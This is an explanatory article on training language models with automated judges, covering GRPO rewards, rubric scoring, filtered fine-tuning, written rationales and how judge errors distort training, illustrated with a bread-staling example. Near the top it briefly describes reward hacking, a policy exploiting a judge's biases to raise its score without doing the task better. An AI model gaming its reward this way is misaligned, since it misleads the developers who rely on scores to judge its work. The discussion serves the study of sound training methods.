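# Training a language model on an automated judge's score or on its written rationale

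## What an automated judge produces and the ways to train on it

An automated judge is a program, usually a large language model, that evaluates text written by another language model. Researchers use such judges to grade finished models and, increasingly, to train new ones, in which case the judge's evaluations determine how the model changes. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the next action, which for a language model is the next word. The policy's complete output for a prompt is a response, also called a rollout or completion. The judge is a second model, or sometimes a frozen copy of the policy, and its weights normally stay fixed while the policy trains.

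A judge returns a score, which is a number or an accept/reject verdict, and often a rationale, which is a written explanation of the score. Papers also call the rationale a critique, verbal feedback or a grading trace. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) divides the rationale into an explanation of the result and feedback on how to improve the text. For example, "the summary omits the main finding" is explanation, and "put the main finding in the first sentence" is feedback. A rationale can contain both, but it may also explain the score without giving the policy a fix to act on. A judge can also compare two responses instead of grading one, though the two methods don't always agree. According to the survey, a judge may give one response a 5 and another a 4, yet not prefer the first when it sees them side by side.

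A judge is mostly unnecessary when a mechanical check exists, such as an answer key for a sum or tests for a program. But many tasks have no such check, including those in medicine and much of science (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Rubrics as Rewards*) and creative writing (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Grad2Reward*). Older automatic metrics count the words that an answer shares with a reference text, which works badly on open-ended tasks (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *From Generation to Judgment*).

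People can grade open-ended answers, but automated judges cost much less. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of one piece of human preference data at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the AI equivalent at less than a cent. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a total judge cost of about $12 for a small reinforcement-learning run of 50 steps. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback is consistent but biased. That bias is a problem for training because it doesn't average out over many responses, as noise tends to, and the policy can learn to exploit it. Gaining score by exploiting the judge's errors, without doing the task any better, is called reward hacking.

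### Eight responses to one prompt

Suppose a user asks why bread goes stale and whether keeping it in the fridge helps, and wants a source. (The starch in the crumb recrystallises over time, faster in a fridge and hardly at all in a freezer.) The policy writes eight responses, and the judge gives each an overall rating out of 10 with a one-sentence rationale.

| Response | Score | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
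| A | 2 | Blames staling on drying alone, recommends the fridge and cites nothing. |
| B | 4 | Answers both questions correctly but cites an article that does not exist. |
| C | 4 | Has the right facts and a real source, in an order that a reader cannot follow. |
| D | 4 | Explains staling well from a real source but never answers the question about the fridge. |
| E | 5 | Gets both answers right, too briefly to explain what happens to the starch. |
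| F | 5 | Gets both answers right but surrounds them with baking advice that nobody requested. |
| G | 7 | Answers both questions clearly from a real source but does not mention the freezer. |
| H | 9 | Explains the starch, warns against the fridge, recommends the freezer and cites a real source; one technical term lacks a definition. |

The average score is 5. B needs an honest citation, C needs reordering, and D is missing a paragraph, but all three have the same score, so a reader can't tell them apart from the scores alone.

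Many judges work from a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good response. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write one for every prompt, with 7 to 20 items, working from a reference answer. The judge can then check each criterion separately. If $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it does not, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

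*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of sum, with negative weights for properties that a response should not have. For the bread prompt, a rubric might have four criteria: the response explains staling (essential, weight 1.0), answers the fridge question (essential, 1.0), puts its facts in a readable order (important, 0.7) and avoids invented sources (a pitfall, 0.9). Gunjal and colleagues give these weights to the same three labels, and 0.3 to a fourth label, "optional". B fails only the last criterion and gets 2.7/3.6, or 0.75. C gets 0.81 and D gets 0.72. These scores are higher than the overall ratings in the table, which shows how much a score depends on how the judge reaches it. The judge has also identified what is wrong with each response, but the sum loses that information.

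The alternative is to give the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues got their strongest results this way. They tested on HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations graded with physician-written rubrics. In one set of runs, a policy trained on bare 1–10 ratings reached 23.9%, while a policy whose judge had a rubric for each prompt, based on a reference answer, reached 35.9%. Rubrics written without reference answers produced about two thirds of that gain, bringing the policy to 32.0%. When the judge saw a reference answer but no rubric, the policy did nearly as well, at 31.7%. Grading by rubric may favour policies that were trained on rubrics.

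### Two ways to change the policy

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the policy to make a target text more probable given a prompt, one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). The target can come from any source, such as a human expert, a stronger model, or the policy itself. SFT treats every target as correct and cannot mark a text as one to avoid. If response H is the target, the policy becomes more likely to write H, including its undefined term.

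In reinforcement learning (RL), the policy writes some responses, a judge or a mechanical check scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less so. The cycle then repeats with new responses. This training is on-policy, meaning that the responses come from the current policy. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, a response counts as better if it scores above the average for the same prompt, and its advantage is roughly its margin over that average. With an average of 5, training makes G and H more probable and A to D less probable, and leaves E and F about where they were. Lambert similarly contrasts SFT, which teaches specific text token by token, with RL, which works on whole responses and includes negative feedback.

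### Five uses of a judgement

Developers most often use the score as a reward, as just described. A simpler method, called filtered fine-tuning or rejection sampling, uses the score as a filter. With a threshold of 7, the developer keeps only G and H and runs SFT on them.

The rationale can be used directly in training, as a target or as a condition. When it is a target, the policy learns to predict its text, such as the complaint about the citation after writing B. When it is a condition, the rationale is in the prompt and the policy learns to produce a response that fits it.

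The written rationale can also guide a correction. The policy reads response D together with the remark about the fridge and writes a second version that answers both questions. Training then makes that second version more probable as a *first* answer, without any critique in the input. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies both this method and the prediction of rationales. The paper starts from the problem that a user wants a good answer straight away, when no critique is available.

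Finally, the rationale can be used to improve the judge, in which case the policy may never receive it. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) does this for short stories. An expert evaluator writes a detailed critique of a story and scores it. A language model compares the critique and score with the output of a cheaper, weaker judge, then writes a rubric meant to bring the weak judge's scores closer to the expert's. The policy trains on the weak judge's score.

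Each of these uses involves a choice of training method (SFT or RL) and a separate choice of whether to use the judge's score or its rationale.

| Use | Part of the judgement | How the policy trains |
|---|---|---|
| Score as reward | Score | RL |
| Score as filter | Score | SFT on accepted responses |
| Rationale as target or condition | Rationale | SFT, or an extra objective alongside RL |
| Rationale as guide to a correction | Rationale, often with a score to select or weight the corrections | SFT or RL on the corrected response |
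| Rationale as training data for the judge | Rationale for the judge, score for the policy | Usually RL |

The judge's output and the training method are separate choices, but they are easy to confuse because RL is usually paired with scores and SFT with text. An experiment that compares RL on scores with SFT on rationales changes both at once, so it can't show which change mattered. Song and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison. Their method trains on corrected responses and weights each by its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If the reward is 0 or 1 and nothing is subtracted, the method becomes filtered fine-tuning on the successful corrections. Both versions use the rationale in the same way and differ only in the training rule. The filtered version did worse in their experiments. They attribute this to the failed corrections, which have zero weight when no average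 is subtracted and so contribute nothing to training.

In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) prefer to order training methods on a single scale, by how much each compresses language feedback. Methods that keep the full critique are at one end, methods that reduce a judgement to one scalar are at the other, and filtering is in between. The scale is useful for methods that train on the rationale but less convincing for filters. A filter keeps the full text of the response but only a yes or no from the judge, which is less information about the judge's opinion than a ten-point reward keeps.

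### Where these methods came from

Training on written feedback began with human critics. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) took 100 pieces of human feedback on machine-written summaries, had a model revise the summaries accordingly, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the revisions. Evaluators preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to human-written ones about 51% of the time. Some earlier dialogue research had used language feedback to train models to rank candidate replies, but not to generate them. Later in 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced the human critic with a model and introduced the term "reinforcement learning from AI feedback". Rubrics were used mainly for evaluation until 2025, when Gunjal and colleagues, among others, used them as rewards. Song and colleagues brought text feedback into RL in early 2026, and the idea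 has since been used in products. Lambert describes how Cursor trained its Composer 2.5 coding model partly on short textual hints, which a judging pass inserts where it finds a bug.

### The rationale that nobody uses

Many current judges already write a rationale, so getting one takes no extra computation. Under a widely copied prompt that Lambert reproduces, the judge writes a short explanation and then its verdict. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a broader move from reward models, which often output only a score, to judges that reason before they decide. Both *J1* (2025) and *JudgePanel* (2026) treat a judge's output as reasoning followed by a verdict.

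Reward training usually uses the judge's verdict and discards its reasoning. *Autorubric*, for example, produces an explanation and a score for every criterion but uses only the scores in its reward. Zhang and colleagues object to using the judge as a black box, but they look for information inside its network rather than in a written rationale. Their judge answers only true or false for each criterion. Their method measures how strongly each token of the response influenced that answer inside the network, and divides the reward among the tokens accordingly. For response B, this might concentrate the reward signal on particular words, but it would not produce the sentence "this article does not exist".

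The discarded text may not be good teaching material. *J1* trains its judge mainly by rewarding correct verdicts, with a further reward for reaching the correct verdict in both orders of the two responses. Neither reward depends on whether the reasoning identifies the actual fault. A judge trained this way could correctly rank D below G but criticize D's tone instead of its failure to answer the fridge question, and a policy that revised D on that advice would still leave the question unanswered.

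## Using the score as a reward

GRPO turns the judge's scores into changes to the policy's weights in four steps. The policy samples a group of responses to one prompt, and the judge scores each of them. The training program then subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the response's advantage. Finally, it makes every token of a response more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, with a push proportional to the advantage. For $G$ responses with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

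$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The eight bread responses have a mean score of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Response | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Advantage | -1.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Responses that score below average also change the policy. Training lowers the probability of A, which recommends the fridge, three times as strongly as it lowers the probability of B, C or D. E and F are both correct, but they contribute nothing because their scores equal the average.

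All tokens of a response share its advantage. B's accurate sentences about starch get the same -0.5 as its invented citation, and H's undefined term gets the same 2 as its good advice. The policy can still learn which parts matter, because the same content appears in several responses. The six responses that give the right answer about the fridge have advantages that add up to 2, while those of the other two, A and D, add up to -2. On balance, this group therefore pushes the policy towards the right answer, but learning finer distinctions takes many groups.

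### The formulas

GRPO is a version of the policy gradient, which Lambert writes as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $J$ for its expected score. The policy gives token $a_t$ the probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the prompt plus all earlier tokens. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the log-probability fastest, and the advantage $A_t$ sets the size and sign of the step. In GRPO, $A_t$ is the same for every token of a response.

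Raw scores could replace advantages, but training would be much noisier. All eight scores are positive, so training would push up the probability of every response, even A, and the policy would learn only from differences in the size of these pushes. Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the response reduces the noise without changing the expected gradient. The group mean does depend on the response, since it includes that response's own score, but this only shrinks every margin to 7/8 of its size against the mean of the other seven. H, for example, is 4 points above the mean of all eight and 4.57 above the mean of the other seven.

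Dividing by the standard deviation is more debatable. If half of a group scores 5 and half scores 6, the advantages are -1 and 1, the same as if half scores 1 and half scores 9. A one-point difference, which may be within the judge's error, then moves the policy as much as an eight-point difference. A variant called Dr. GRPO therefore only subtracts the mean. The drawback, Lambert notes, is that hard prompts on which only one or two responses succeed count for less. With either version, the policy learns nothing from a group with identical scores. *HDPO* (Ding, 2026) describes this for mathematics problems that the policy always fails.

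The full GRPO objective adds two safeguards. It is the average, over the tokens of each response and then over the responses in the group, of

$$\min\big(A_i\,\rho_{i,t},\ A_i \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the policy generated it. It starts at 1 and changes as developers take gradient steps on the batch, usually one to four. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token of H stops contributing to this batch's gradient once its probability rises to 1.2 times its old value, and a token of A stops once its probability falls to 0.8 times its old value.

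### The KL penalty

Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy, while the KL penalty limits drift over the whole run. The reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before RL, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero at the start and grows as the policy's token probabilities move away from the copy's. This lowers the total reward when the policy drifts into strange text that the judge happens to score highly.

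Older methods subtract the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO normally has it as a separate term. According to Lambert, KL penalties have become less common since RL moved to tasks with mechanical checks, and many training recipes now leave them out. For training with judges, *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) includes the penalty in its objective, while *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) uses no effective penalty.

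Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained a small model to write fiction and measured how often GPT-5.2 preferred its stories to those of the untrained model. Adding a KL penalty lowered this win rate from 73.9% to 50.5% on the FictionBench benchmark and from 69.3% to 55.0% on Creative Writing v3. At that strength, the penalty removed nearly all the improvement measured on FictionBench. A smaller penalty coefficient $\beta$ might have preserved more of it.

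### Building the score

The rubric formula given earlier words every criterion as something desirable, such as "avoids invented sources". Plesner and colleagues follow HealthBench, which uses signed weights instead. The criterion becomes "cites an invented source", with a weight of -0.9, and the denominator contains only the positive weights:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j}.$$

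B's score falls from 0.75 to 1.8/2.7, or 0.67, C's from 0.81 to 0.74, and D's from 0.72 to 0.63. But the old score is always 0.75 times the new one plus 0.25, so GRPO, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, produces the same advantages from either. The choice matters only if the developer skips the division or sets negative scores to zero.

The exact weights may not matter much either. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on several versions of their rubrics and tested the policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. Policies trained on the full rubrics scored 37.2%, the same as those trained on rubrics without pitfalls. Removing the importance labels gave 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria gave 34.9%, the one change that clearly hurt. They suspect that the pitfalls made little difference because a language model has trouble predicting which mistakes the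 policy will make.

A judge can also avoid rating scales altogether by comparing responses in pairs. Motwani and colleagues reward each response with the share of comparisons that it wins against the rest of its group:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} y_{i \succ j},$$

where $y_{i \succ j}$ is 1 if the judge prefers response $i$ to response $j$ and 0 otherwise. If the comparisons follow the order of the bread scores, H gets 1, G gets 6/7 and A gets 0. B, C and D no longer tie by default, because the judge has to choose between them. It also has to choose when all eight responses are good, a case in which ratings would bunch together near the top of the scale.

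Comparing every pair in a group of eight responses takes 28 comparisons per criterion instead of eight ratings. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size, though a tournament could reduce it. The average reward in every group is also always one half, because each comparison has one winner and one loser. The training reward therefore can't show whether the policy is improving, and the developer needs an outside benchmark for that.

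The judge in these experiments was a frozen copy of the untrained policy. Such a judge can still be useful, because recognising a good story seems to be easier than writing one. Motwani and colleagues had a model choose the best of several of its own stories by pairwise comparison. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen story to a single random attempt more than half the time, and did so more often when there were more stories to choose from. Other developers train a special judge. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one for creative writing, Writing-Zero, which compares texts according to written principles.

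### How judge errors reach the advantage

If the judge gives every response an extra point, the mean also rises by one point and no advantage changes. Errors that differ between responses do change the advantages. Suppose the judge fails to notice that C is in an unreadable order and gives it 8 instead of 4. The mean rises to 5.5 and the standard deviation to 2.18. C's advantage goes from -0.5 to 1.15, so training now reinforces the unreadable order. The other seven advantages change too, although the judge scored those responses correctly. H drops from 2 to 1.61, and E and F go from 0 to -0.23. The same error would distort the advantages more in a group of similar responses, where the standard deviation is smaller.

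Grading each response several times and averaging the scores can reduce noise in the reward. If the errors are independent, averaging four grades halves the typical error but takes four times as much grading. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the grades share, such as a bias toward long answers.

Liu and colleagues found that a plain average of different judges' ratings was not enough, although averaging should help with biases that the judges don't share. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with the same rubrics under five different judges. On the English part of HealthBench, the untrained model scored 0.257, and the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 depending on the judge. Training on the average of two judges' ratings produced a model that scored 0.307, compared with 0.296 and 0.338 for the models trained on each of those judges separately.

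Their better method weights each judge's rating by the judge's confidence. A judge that rates on a 1–5 scale assigns a probability to each digit before it outputs one. If it gives 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the expected rating is 4.4 and the variance is 0.24. Each judge's expected rating counts in proportion to $1/(1+\text{variance})$, here 0.81, so a less confident judge has less influence. The method also gives an advantage of zero to any response on which the two judges differ by more than a set amount (1.2 points in the medical runs). With both changes, the policy scored 0.364. With confidence weighting alone, it scored 0.330, below the policies trained on each judge separately (0.338 and 0.339), so most of the benefit came from ignoring disputed responses.

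These differences are hard to separate from chance. In a test with another pair of judges, setting aside 5% of responses raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but setting aside 2% lowered it to 0.273. A filter that helps at 5% probably wouldn't do that much harm at 2%, so ordinary variation between training runs seems a likelier explanation. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Liu and colleagues repeated the training five times, and the advantage over the best single judge (0.412 against 0.406) was not statistically significant.

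A more accurate judge also doesn't reliably train a better policy. Plesner and colleagues screened 52 models as judges and trained policies with 12 of them, on medical, legal and financial tasks. They measured each judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts on single criteria with those of three frontier models, using F1, which penalizes both false and missed "met" verdicts. On HealthBench, GPT oss 20B had a higher F1 than Grok 4.20, but the policy it trained scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for Grok's. Part of the reason may be that F1 ignores the criteria's weights and whether an error changes the order of the responses within a group, which is what GRPO learns from.

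This tolerance has limits. The least accurate judge, with an F1 of 0.54, left a 1.7-billion-parameter policy well below its untrained score. Qwen3 8B did similar harm despite an F1 of about 0.76. Yet Gemma 4 26B, which also had an F1 of 0.76 on the harder HealthBench tasks, trained some of the best policies. Gemma cost $0.45 per 1,000 graded tasks, against $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6 under the more careful procedure that the paper used for reference grades. On average, policies trained with Gemma improved 95% as much as those trained with the best judge in each comparison. However, Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing the results and never trained a policy on Opus's grades, so it is unknown whether Opus would have trained better policies.

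### Results on tasks without a mechanical check

Much of this work follows *Rubrics as Rewards*, in which Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with 16 responses per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Compared with training on 1–10 ratings alone, their best rubric method gave relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA Diamond gain is smaller but perhaps more convincing, because that benchmark has an answer key. GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the HealthBench grader, so some of the HealthBench gain could be specific to its grading.

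In the HealthBench runs described earlier, rubrics written by people did about as well as machine-written ones (34.8% vs. 35.9%). SFT on expert answers reached only 20.4%, but it differed from the rubric runs in both training signal and training method.

The fiction experiments of Motwani and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because people judged the results. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, in random order, and chose the trained model's story over the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained for more than 1,000 steps on pairwise rewards. The judge began with one criterion and added another every 100 steps, and the newest always carried half of the total weight. On FictionBench, the policy trained with the full method won 73.9% of comparisons with the untrained model, while a policy trained on absolute rubric scores won 57.5%.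 Training also raised the model's win rate against Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the same family, from 1.8% to 27.9%.

For fiction, most of the gain came from pairwise comparisons. Pairwise rewards with all criteria present from the start reached 69.6% on FictionBench, while gradually added criteria with absolute scores reached 55.7%. On HealthBench, most of the gain came from adding criteria gradually. The full method improved the score by 14.6%, and the version with absolute scores improved it by 13.4%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can score a criterion like "lists all side effects" consistently without a comparison, but needs one to assess whether a plot is clear.

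Motwani and colleagues' HealthBench result also complicates Gunjal and colleagues' earlier conclusion that a fixed list of general criteria works poorly and that each prompt needs its own rubric. Training with the same 13 criteria for every prompt did slightly better than training on prompt-specific rubrics, which gave an improvement of 13.5%. However, Motwani and colleagues drew the 13 criteria from HealthBench's own grading rubrics. A general list probably works well when it is fitted to the test, but this result doesn't show that it works well in general.

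Training improved the model's fiction, but unevenly. As the grader on Creative Writing v3, Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model's stories 59.2% of the time but gave them slightly lower rubric scores than the untrained model's (40.0 against 40.8). The win rate on that benchmark ranged from 51.4% to 72.1%, depending on the order in which the criteria were introduced.

Judge rewards have also helped with research reports. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) trained search agents with rubrics that consider citations, and one of them scored 37.5 on DeepResearch Bench, a test of long research reports, against 34.8 with plain GRPO. The way the rubric reward was added to the total reward made a large difference. Giving the rubric reward to all responses cut a 4-billion-parameter agent's score on one search benchmark from 17.5 to 13.3.

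### Rewards for single tokens

In all of these experiments, every token of a response has the same advantage. Grad2Reward, the method of Zhang and colleagues mentioned earlier, instead divides the reward according to each token's influence on the judge's true-or-false answers. The judge is a frozen copy of the initial policy. For each token of the response, the method computes the gradient of the log-probability of the judge's answer with respect to the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. The product of gradient and embedding estimates how much the token contributed to the answer:

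$$b_t = \mathbf{g}_t^{\top}\mathbf{e}_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(b_t/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(b_k/\tau)}, \qquad r_t = \alpha_t\, r.$$

The second step turns the contributions into shares that add up to 1, with $\tau$ controlling how concentrated they are. The third step divides the reward $r$ according to these shares. When there are several criteria, the method adds up the token rewards from each criterion the judge marks as true.

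Each token's credit is its own reward $r_t$ plus the rewards of all later tokens, because an early token affects everything after it. Suppose a response of four tokens earns 0.8 in total, with shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. The token rewards are 0.08, 0.16, 0.48 and 0.08, so the credits are 0.80, 0.72, 0.56 and 0.08. GRPO then normalises these credits over all tokens of all responses in the group. The third token had by far the most influence on the judge, but the two before it receive more credit. The method therefore mainly separates the tokens that lead up to the decisive passage from those after it.

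The wording of a criterion matters here, although it made no difference to ordinary GRPO. If the rubric has "avoids invented sources" and B fails it, the answer is false and that criterion gives no token a reward or penalty. If the rubric has "cites an invented source" with a negative weight, the answer is true and the penalty goes to the tokens that most influenced it, ideally those of the citation.

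Zhang and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four medical and scientific datasets, and had two separate models grade the results. Grad2Reward beat ordinary GRPO in all 24 comparisons, by 0.4 to 5.4 points. In 20 of them it also beat RuscaRL, which uses the rubric to guide the policy's attempts during training. On HealthBench and the medical dataset from *Rubrics as Rewards*, ordinary GRPO needed 1.7 to 1.9 times as many training steps to reach the same performance. A stronger judge added little on HealthBench, where the 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 44.5 as its own judge and 45.9 with a 30-billion-parameter judge.

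The gain seems to depend on how the method measures influence. Two simpler versions, which used only the size of the gradient, scored 38.7 and 38.0 on HealthBench with the smallest model, below ordinary GRPO's 39.5. The paper presents both as improvements over GRPO, but the table for that comparison repeats the untrained model's scores in the GRPO row. On the other datasets, the simpler versions were sometimes better than GRPO and sometimes worse, so dividing the reward crudely among tokens does not reliably improve training.

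## Using the score as a filter for supervised fine-tuning

Filtered fine-tuning uses the judge's scores to select training data, without advantages, clipping or a KL penalty. The judge scores several of the policy's responses to each prompt, and the developer runs SFT on those that reach a threshold, or only on the best response to each prompt. The fine-tuned policy can then generate new responses for another round. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), STaR, ReST and ReST-EM follow this pattern.

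In the bread example, a threshold of 7 keeps G and H. SFT gives them equal weight although G scored 7 and H scored 9, whereas GRPO gave H twice the advantage of G. The threshold drops E and F, which are correct, along with A. Keeping the best of eight would leave only H. The choice of rule also affects which prompts the policy learns from. A threshold keeps many responses from easy prompts and perhaps none from hard ones, while best-of-n keeps one from every prompt, even if the best response scored only 3.

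In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran five rounds of this cycle with Qwen3 4B on three kinds of planning puzzle, with 1,000 tasks each. A program checked the plans, so there were no judge-model errors. In each round, they trained the model on the shortest valid plan found so far for each task. Keeping several solutions per task worked less well. The number of solved tasks roughly tripled for two kinds of puzzle and rose fivefold for the third. The training tasks were also the test tasks, so some of the gain may come from remembered solutions. But the later models also found longer plans, up to about 35 steps in a block-stacking puzzle where the original model mostly stopped at 20.

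### Why one step equals a policy-gradient step

Let $a(y)$ be 1 if the judge accepts response $y$ and 0 if it does not. If RL uses this verdict as the reward and subtracts no baseline, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[a(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

SFT follows the average gradient of the log-probability over the accepted responses only. If the current policy wrote those responses, and the judge accepts a share $p$ of what it writes, that average is

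$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \mid a(y)=1\big] = \frac{1}{p}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[a(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. In the bread example, RL adds up the gradients for G and H and divides by eight, while SFT divides the same sum by two, so the SFT step is four times as long. A smaller learning rate can offset this. Corrêa and colleagues state this result for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method.

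The scale factor is the same for every prompt as long as the developer pools all accepted responses. If the developer instead keeps one response per prompt, as in the planning experiment, a prompt that the policy solves once in eight attempts counts as much as one it always solves. Hard prompts then have more influence than they would in RL with the same 0/1 reward.

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that SFT, unlike GRPO, lacks a baseline. If GRPO used the accept/reject verdict as the reward for the bread responses, the group mean would be 0.25, so accepted responses would score 0.75 above it and rejected ones 0.25 below. Filtering instead gives them weights of 1 and 0. A baseline mainly reduces noise, so leaving it out makes little difference to the average update over many groups, but it can matter a lot in a single group. When the judge accepts all eight responses,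 GRPO doesn't change the policy, but SFT still pushes it towards whatever it happened to write. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* restores a baseline by subtracting the policy's current success rate from each target's weight, so that prompts the policy has already mastered count for little.

### What breaks the equality

The derivation needs responses from the current policy, so strictly it covers only one step. After that step the policy has changed but the responses haven't. Suppose an older policy $\beta$ wrote the data. An SFT step on the accepted responses then equals an on-policy step with the reward

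$$a(y)\,\frac{\beta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}.$$

An accepted response that the older policy was twice as likely to write as the current one gets a reward of 2 instead of 1. Training on reused data therefore moves the policy back towards its earlier behaviour. Corrêa and colleagues include these weights in their result for training sets that mix old and new solutions.

Training for many epochs on one dataset has the same effect. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) illustrates the result with a two-armed slot machine. The left arm pays out half the time and the right arm always does. A policy that picks at random pulls each arm equally often, so after filtering for payouts, the data contains two right pulls for every left pull. A policy trained until it matches this data will pull the right arm two thirds of the time. Its average reward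 is 5/6, up from 3/4, but always pulling right would earn 1.

Repeating the cycle fixes this. If the new policy collects fresh data, the ratio of right to left pulls among the payouts becomes 4:1 and then 8:1, and the average reward rises to 9/10 and then 17/18. Filtered fine-tuning with frequent resampling therefore approaches the RL solution, while a single round stops short of it even with many epochs.

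An arm in this example is more like a habit, such as citing sources from memory, than a single response. A judge may always give the same verdict on the same text, but responses that show the habit will pass on some prompts and fail on others. The policy still has the habit after one round of filtering, because some of the accepted responses show it.

Leaving out the rejected responses also helps when the data is old. Training that lowers the log-probability of a bad response can keep lowering it forever, since the logarithm has no lower limit. This may wreck the policy long after it has stopped writing that response. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* notes that an objective without negative examples has an upper limit, which keeps training stable.

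The equality fails most clearly when a stronger model writes the targets. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) rewrites SFT on an expert's answer $y^*$ as on-policy RL with an implied reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y^*)$ for that exact answer and zero for everything else. An answer the policy would write once in a million attempts has an implied reward of a million. This factor cancels out for the policy's own responses, because the policy samples each response in proportion to its probability. The paper considers the factor a major reason why SFT generalizes less well than RL.

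A method called DFT counteracts this by multiplying the loss on each token by the probability that the policy gives the token, as *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes. But the policy then learns least from the tokens it gives the lowest probability, which may be where a teacher could help most. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that the policy also drifts gradually under DFT, which makes training unstable. Adding a KL penalty to DFT gave better results than either DFT alone or plain SFT in mathematics, medicine and programming.

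### Filtered fine-tuning as a lower bound

Qin and Springenberg also work out what SFT optimizes once the policy has moved away from the one that wrote the data. Call the original policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and let $R(y)$ be 1 for accepted responses and 0 for the rest. The current policy's expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\,R(y)\right].$$

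Every positive number $x$ satisfies $x \ge 1+\log x$. Applying this to the ratio gives

$$J(\theta) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[R(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

The expectation on the right is the SFT objective on the accepted responses, multiplied by the share of responses that the judge accepted. SFT therefore increases a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound equals the expected reward at the start of training, when every ratio is 1, and becomes looser as the policy changes. It replaces a ratio of 2 with 1.69, which is close, but it replaces a ratio of 10 with 3.30 and a ratio of 0.1 with -1.30.

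The low ratios explain the result with the two arms. As the policy's probability of writing an accepted response approaches zero, the bound falls without limit, while the true expected reward loses only that response's contribution. SFT therefore keeps the policy close to everything in the accepted set, including the lucky pulls of the left arm, whereas RL can abandon them for something better.

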